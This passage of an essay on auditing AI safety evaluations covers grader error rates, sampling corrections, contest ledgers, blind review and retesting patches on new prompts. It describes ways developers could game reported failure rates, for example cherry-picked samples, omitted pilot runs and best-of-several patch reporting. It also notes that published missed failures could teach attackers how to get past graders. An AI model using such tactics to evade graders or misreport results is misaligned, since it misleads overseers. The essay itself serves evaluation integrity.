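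The method works only if the first verdict alone affects which outputs are re-checked. A developer could defeat it by choosing 500 passes that were one-line refusals, finding nothing wrong with them, and applying that result to all 5,753 passes. It could also draw several samples and report only the most favorable one. To prevent both, the developer would have to hand over all the outputs before an outsider draws the sample.

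Small numbers are a harder problem. In the scan example, one fewer missed case among the 40 biopsies can raise the corrected detection rate from 77% to 87%, and finding no missed cases raises it to 100%. Cronin and Vickers discuss a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported 100% because it found no missed cases. A single one would have cut the figure to about 70%.

The same thing can happen with a fairly safe model. Suppose the true failure rate is 2% and the grader wrongly flags 1% of safe outputs and misses 16.4% of unsafe ones. Only about 33 of 9,735 passes would be unsafe, and a sample of 500 passes would include none of them about 18% of the time. Finding one, two or three would put the estimated miss rate at about 10%, 19% or 26%. The estimated failure rate varies less, since each missed failure found adds only 0.2 percentage points. Reviewers who find none should still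 report that up to 0.6% of the passes could be unsafe, not that the grader misses nothing.

In the main example, the two-sided sample takes 1,000 readings and gives a better estimate of the rate than correcting every false flag, which means reading all 4,247 flags. Developers may object that most passes are plain refusals and that reading them is a poor use of experts' time. Reviewers can read fewer of the obvious refusals and more of the long answers, as long as they scale up the results for each group separately.

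Sorting outputs into flags and passes hardly helps when the grader is this poor. Reading 1,000 outputs at random, regardless of the grader's verdict, would give a margin of error of about 1.9 points, compared with 1.7 for the two-sided sample. If the grader wrongly flagged only 1% of safe outputs, the two-sided sample's margin would fall to about 1.1 points.

### Correcting the rate from known error rates

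A developer that knows the grader's error rates can correct the raw rate without rereading anything. It only has to rearrange the raw-rate formula:

true rate = (raw rate − f) / (1 − m − f)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction for screening tests in 1978, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* derives it for automated graders. In the main example, it gives (42.47% − 37.9%) / 45.7% = 10.0%. The result doesn't depend on which flags the developer contests, because the calculation starts from the raw rate.

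The correction fails if m and f were measured on data that the grader handles differently from the new model's answers. Suppose the new model writes in a plainer style, so the grader wrongly flags 36% of its safe answers instead of 37.9%. The raw rate would be 40.8%, and the formula would give 6.3% instead of 10%. Each point of error in f shifts the corrected rate by about two points here. If the grader flagged 30% of safe answers, the formula would give −5.6%. Applying these error rates to the 18.65% that Maple and colleagues reported for all eight models under attack would give a corrected failure rate of −42%. A negative rate is easy to recognize as an error, but 6.3% would look plausible.

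*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the correction still works if the failure rate differs between the data used to measure the grader and the actual test, as long as the grader's error rates on safe answers and on unsafe answers are the same in both. That assumption is doubtful when the answers come from different models.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested correcting the scores of two openly downloadable models with the same grader error rates. On biology questions, Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the raw verdicts of two automated graders put it 11.5 and 12.7 points behind. The shared correction widened these gaps to 21.8 and 33.0 points, with margins of error that excluded the true difference. The graders were much worse at judging Gemma's answers than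 Qwen's. On mathematics questions, where the graders' error rates looked similar for both models, the shared correction still turned a near tie into a clear loss for Gemma.

These tests measured knowledge, and safety graders may be either more or less consistent across models. Fiedler recommends reporting 1 − m − f for each model separately, with its uncertainty, and weakening the claim when the figure is low or differs between models. Methods that use human labels on the tested model's own answers did better. One of them correctly put Gemma ahead in biology, although it estimated the lead at 13 to 15 points. A two-sided sample has the same advantage, because reviewers read outputs from the test they are correcting.

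The correction also may not save work. Measuring m and f requires labelling outputs by hand, and the same effort could go into labelling a random sample from the test. By Lee and colleagues' formula, if a grader errs equally often in both directions and the true failure rate is 10%, it must be right about 93% of the time before correcting it beats reading the same number of outputs by hand. None of the seven graders they assessed with Chatbot Arena votes was accurate enough at any failure rate, though GPT-4.1-mini was on an easier benchmark. The saving comes from reusing m and f on later models, when the correction is least reliable. Reuse also lets a developer pick a calibration set that favours its results. Using 39% for f instead of 37.9% would lower the corrected rate in the main example from 10.0% to 7.8%.

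### A public ledger of contests

A ledger would record every flag, whether the developer contested it and on what grounds, and who decided the outcome and why. It would also show whether any new result came from a rereading, a rerun or a patch. The system card would report the raw and adjusted rates together.

In the example, readers would see 4,247 flags, 3,411 of them overturned, a raw rate of 42.5% and an adjusted rate of 8.4%. They could compare developers' raw rates, so a developer would gain less by contesting more flags than its competitors. Both rates would still omit the 164 missed failures. But if the ledger also showed that the developer had reread all 4,247 flags and no passes, readers would know that the adjusted rate was probably too low.

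Test software could record most of this automatically, leaving people to write only the reasons. This would help because developers and evaluators tend not to fill in forms. Reuel and colleagues built their evaluation cards from existing records partly because earlier documentation that relied on manual entry had seen little use. Current practice is far from a full ledger, since 96.5% of the results in their collection lacked at least one of the basic settings needed to reproduce them.

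A developer could keep its ledger short by calling the first run a pilot, adjusting the grader's instructions, and starting the ledger with the second run. It could also enter the same explanation, "grader error", 3,411 times. The ledger therefore has to begin with the first verdict, and someone outside the developer needs a count of the runs. A commentary in SC Media proposes that outside testers keep a dated record of every run, including the version of the test software and the model's safeguard settings. The record is meant to let customers check whether a defect discovered months later affected their own test, but an auditor could also use it to count the runs a developer left out.

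### When silence means the worst

Economists have studied whether sellers will publish this kind of information without being required to. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom 2008) gives the example of a salesman whose chart shows that one furnace costs less than another over its lifetime. A buyer might reasonably wonder which comparisons the salesman left out.

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in 1981 that, under certain conditions, buyers can infer what sellers don't disclose. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) summarises the reasoning, which also applies to failure rates. Suppose five developers have true rates of 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% and 25%, and customers know these rates but not which developer has which. If nobody publishes, customers assume 15% for everyone, so the developers at 5% and 10% gain by publishing. Customers then assume 20% for the remaining three,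 so the developer at 15% publishes too. They then assume 22.5% for the last two, so the developer at 20% publishes, and customers know that the one still silent has a rate of 25%.

This works only if publishing is truthful and free, customers know that every developer has a figure, and customers draw the right conclusion from silence. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) examines why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that they could publish without harming the business. In the model that grew out of this work, the market can't tell whether a silent manager has any news.

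If each of the five developers has a 50% chance of having measured its rate, some will be silent because they have nothing to publish. Customers would then assume that a silent developer's rate is about 17%. Developers that measured 15% or less would still publish, but those that measured 20% or 25% would do better to stay silent, because customers could not tell them apart from developers that never measured.

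AI safety testing is closer to this second situation. When OpenAI's researchers reread failures by Anthropic's models in 2025, for example, they didn't say how many verdicts they had overturned, and readers can't tell whether they kept a count. If every developer had to keep a ledger and state publicly that it has one, readers would know that the count existed, even if the ledger stayed private. Customers would then have good reason to suspect a developer that refused to give its totals.

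Duke University (2025) lecture notes list the cost of publishing as another reason why silence need not mean the worst. A developer with a middling figure may decide that publishing isn't worth it. For safety results, the cost can include lawsuits. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that only 4 of 13 companies tested for risks before release and reported the results at release. The index suggests that reporting risks could increase a company's liability, while publishing capability scores helps it sell the model.

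A developer may also not know how readers would react. Some customers would see 3,411 overturned flags as diligence, and others would see them as an attempt to explain failures away. CLS Blue Sky Blog describes research on firms that stay silent because they are unsure what their audience wants.

People often fail to treat a seller's silence as bad news, even when they should. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a laboratory game in which participants with private information disclosed good news and withheld bad news. Many of the other players were not suspicious enough of silence unless they received repeated feedback. Customers choosing an AI model rarely get such feedback.

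*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026) notes that AI suppliers can publish their best benchmark results and say little about safety risks. It cites research on food labels, where makers of healthier products disclosed nutritional information voluntarily and makers of unhealthy ones often didn't. Compulsory labels changed what people bought. These findings are a reasonable argument for a compulsory ledger, although a failure rate is harder to interpret than a calorie count.

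The main risk of a compulsory ledger is that newspapers would report the 42.5%, which is much further from the truth than the 8.4%. Developers with harsh graders would be hurt most. A developer could respond by publishing the two-sided estimate of 10.0% next to both figures, so the ledger would also give developers a reason to commission such an estimate.

### What a count of overturned flags proves

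A developer that wins many contests will want to use the total as evidence against the grader. The total is a minimum count of the grader's errors, as it was for the successful appeals that Agarwal and colleagues analysed. Their paper notes that selection makes this bound loose but cannot reverse it.

For the same reason, nobody has to wait for every appeal to finish. In their example of a million removals, a 3% limit and 47,000 eventual reversals, the platform reaches its limit at the 30,000th reversal, when about 64% of the reversals have arrived.

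Now suppose the developer in the main example contests 2,000 of its 4,247 flags and wins 1,500. At least 1,500 flags were false, or 35% of the total. If the grader's maker had promised that no more than 25% of flags would be false, it broke the promise unless more than 29% of the developer's wins were mistaken. The wins also set a minimum for f. The safe outputs consist of the false flags and the safe passes, and there can't be more than 5,753 safe passes. The grader therefore wrongly flagged at least 1,500 of 7,253 safe outputs, or about 21%. (The true figure is 37.9%.)

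The successful appeals show almost nothing about the model. Its failure rate could be anywhere from 0% to 85%, because 2,747 other flags still stand and nobody has read the 5,753 passes. The appeals also don't show that this grader is worse than one whose flags nobody contested.

Evidence of missed failures works the same way. If outsiders with access to the test found 100 unsafe outputs among those the grader passed, the grader missed at least 100. Since no more than 2,747 of its flags can be right, it missed at least 3.5% of the unsafe outputs. An unsafe answer a user got from the model after the test wouldn't count, because the grader never judged it.

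The method takes few resources, but its reliability depends on who grants the appeals. A platform has little reason to reverse its own removal without cause, since doing so admits a mistake, but a developer benefits from overturning a flag on its own model, so some of its 1,500 wins may be undeserved. Agarwal and colleagues suggest having people reread a random sample of the granted appeals under the original standard, without knowing the outcome. If they rejected 20 of 200 wins, the share of undeserved wins would probably be no more than about 15%, which would mean that at least 1,275 of the flags were false.

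A benchmark operator that judges contests has the opposite incentive, since each successful contest makes its grader look worse. It could report fewer errors by refusing more contests, without improving the grader. It could also set a limit so high that no plausible number of successful contests would exceed it. Agarwal and colleagues want platforms to publish the target they use internally and to fix it before the results arrive. They note that the European Union's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, requires accuracy figures but no target set in advance, so a count of reversals cannot show that a platform missed its target.

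A two-sided sample also provides a check on how many flags the developer overturned. In the main example, about 80% of a 500-flag sample would turn out to be false. Allowing for chance, the share among all flags would be no more than about 84%, or roughly 3,560 flags. If the developer had overturned 3,800, it had probably overturned some real failures too, or the two counts came from different sets of outputs.

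Agarwal and colleagues show that a contradiction like this is evidence of a fault in the measurement, not of how good the original decisions were. If more removals are wrong, a sound audit also finds more errors, so no contradiction appears. The comparison is therefore a poor test of a platform's moderators, but it is more useful for AI tests, where the worry is often that the developer's re-examination was too generous.

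### A reviewer who doesn't know the first verdict

Lenient reviewers can also bias a two-sided sample. If they wrongly clear 10% of the unsafe outputs in both the flagged and passed groups and make no other mistakes, the estimate falls from 10.0% to 9.0%. In a one-sided review, the same leniency lowers the adjusted rate from 8.4% to 7.5%. Independent reviewers could recover those 0.8 points, but not the 1.6 points lost by not reviewing the passes.

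Review is safest when reviewers do not know whose model they are judging or what the first verdict was, and when they follow a rule fixed before the test. Hiding the verdict does not work if the developer sends only contested flags, because the reviewers will know that every item was flagged. Passes have to be mixed in with the flags, so a blind review is easiest to run as a two-sided sample. Hiding the model's identity is harder, since models have recognisable styles and sometimes name themselves.

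Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors register their questions, measures and criteria for success before they know the results. The final record would include companies' objections, and disputes the normal process couldn't settle could go to arbitration. Lead auditors would hold no shares in the company, and their pay wouldn't depend on the findings. Brundage and colleagues admit that this may not be enough, because an auditor may still believe that future work depends on pleasing the client.

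Developers can fairly say that outside reviewers lack context. A reviewer may not know that a chemical procedure appears in school textbooks, or that an AI agent's apparently destructive command ran on a simulated server. One solution is for reviewers to judge each output twice, first without help and then with the developer's written argument, and to record both verdicts. Readers would then see how many verdicts the arguments changed. But the developer will argue only for overturning flags, so somebody else should argue against a random sample of the outputs that passed.

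A rule fixed in advance can still be lenient. If it counts instructions as unsafe only when they would work in practice, reviewers will find fewer failures among both the flags and the passes, and blinding won't correct this. The public needs to see the rule to judge whether it is too lenient. The two readings also take more work than the developer's own review, especially since safety reviewers often disagree on borderline answers and may need a third person to settle them.

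An independent decision is of little use if the developer can keep it out of the record. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 companies' published safety policies and gave all of them zero on whether they commit to letting outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression. The four companies that let METR publish its *Frontier Risk Report* without their approval went beyond what their policies require, but they could refuse next time.

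### New prompts after a patch

Suppose, as in the earlier rerun example, that each of 1,000 prompts has a 20% chance of producing an unsafe answer, and 200 of them do. If the developer patches the model and retests only those 200 prompts, a patch that did nothing would appear to fix about 160 of them. A patch that prevented half of all failures would leave about 20 failures, so the published rate would be 2% when the true rate is 10%.

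Testing the patch on new prompts avoids this. The tester should also run the old version on them, because a lower failure rate could otherwise just mean that the new prompts were easier. The set should include harmless prompts too, to check whether the patch makes the model refuse too much.

The original failure belongs in the record because it still describes the earlier version, and because readers need to know how many attempts the developer made. If a developer tries five patches that each leave a true failure rate of 10%, and tests them all on the same 300 new prompts, the best of the five will typically show a failure rate of about 8%. If the card reports only that result, readers will think the chosen patch was better than the others.

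Keeping the prompts secret is hard when the developer runs the model on its own servers, because the developer can see whatever the tester sends. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to view, keep or train on test material without the auditor's permission. They also suggest adding marked data so that auditors can later check whether a company has trained a model on it.

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, by the AAIMES Network of government AI institutes, recommends that impartial third parties withhold part of each test so they can compare a model's results on the public and private parts and see whether it has learned the public one. The network says that testers would have to withhold a large share to reduce this risk substantially, because developers can use released prompts to generate similar ones for training, but it doesn't specify the exact amount.

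Engineers repairing a failure can have all the details of the original, as long as the tester keeps different prompts for checking the repair. If the failure is dangerous, the developer can release the patch immediately and call its effect provisional until the test is finished. The tester has to write new prompts after every few rounds, because the developer learns something about the test prompts from each result.

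### What attackers could learn

Publishing every flagged failure in full would help attackers and let developers train on the prompts. MLCommons withholds its own prompts for these reasons, and the AAIMES Network also warns against publishing jailbreak methods.

But readers don't need the prompts to check the arithmetic. A ledger can give the number of flags, the number overturned, and the date and type of reason for each decision. Overturned flags are the safest to publish, since the developer has decided that those answers are harmless. It could release a random 50 of them for outsiders to judge, with the prompts removed in case the way they disguise a request also works on another model. Missed failures are much riskier to publish, because attackers could learn from dangerous answers that a grader passed how to get past similar filters. For these, an estimated number is enough for the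 public record.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, proposes that developers leave dangerous details out of their reports and give them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, whose statement would appear in the report. The standard also asks developers to say whether they compared an automated grader with people or with other automated graders, and to describe notable disagreements over how to interpret the results.

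Maple and colleagues already restrict their benchmark's detailed evidence to authorised reviewers. They cite cybersecurity research that found companies' voluntary disclosures are often incomplete, and that formal reporting rules can make them more specific and useful.

A developer could abuse this by calling embarrassing entries dangerous. To guard against that, the independent body could publish the number of entries withheld and check that the printed rates include them. If a failure is still unpatched, the developer could delay publishing the details but include the failure in the totals immediately. Otherwise it would gain from the delay, as nursing homes did when their disputed citations were temporarily hidden.

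### The rules side by side

The table applies each rule to the examples above. The last row uses the patch that prevents half of all failures.

| Rule | What it corrects | Result in the example | Main cost | Easiest way around it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sided sample | Missed failures absent from the adjusted rate | 10.0%, within about 1.7 points | Reading 1,000 outputs | Choosing which passes to read |
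| Public ledger | Hidden differences in how often developers contest flags | 42.5% and 8.4%, printed together | Bad publicity and possible lawsuits | Starting the ledger after a pilot run |
| Minimum from overturned flags | Exaggerated claims about the grader | At least 35% of flags were false | Almost none | Granting undeserved contests |
| Blind independent decision | Real failures wrongly overturned | 8.4% instead of 7.5% | Paying outside experts | Writing a lenient rule in advance |
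| New prompts after a patch | Patches that work only on known prompts | 10% instead of 2% | Writing and protecting new prompts | Reporting the best of several attempts |

Only the two-sided sample brings the missed failures into the published rate. Much of its value comes from combining it with a blind reading, which adds little work once outside reviewers are reading the sample. The ledger is the natural place to report the result, along with the number of patches and retests, and its totals supply the count of wins required for the minimum.

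If a developer can do only one check, the blind two-sided sample would probably improve the rate more than rereading all the flags, and with fewer readings. But it would not correct individual labels, and about 3,000 false flags would remain in the transcripts. Engineers who use the transcripts to write patches, and anyone who studies particular answers, would still need somebody to go through the flags.
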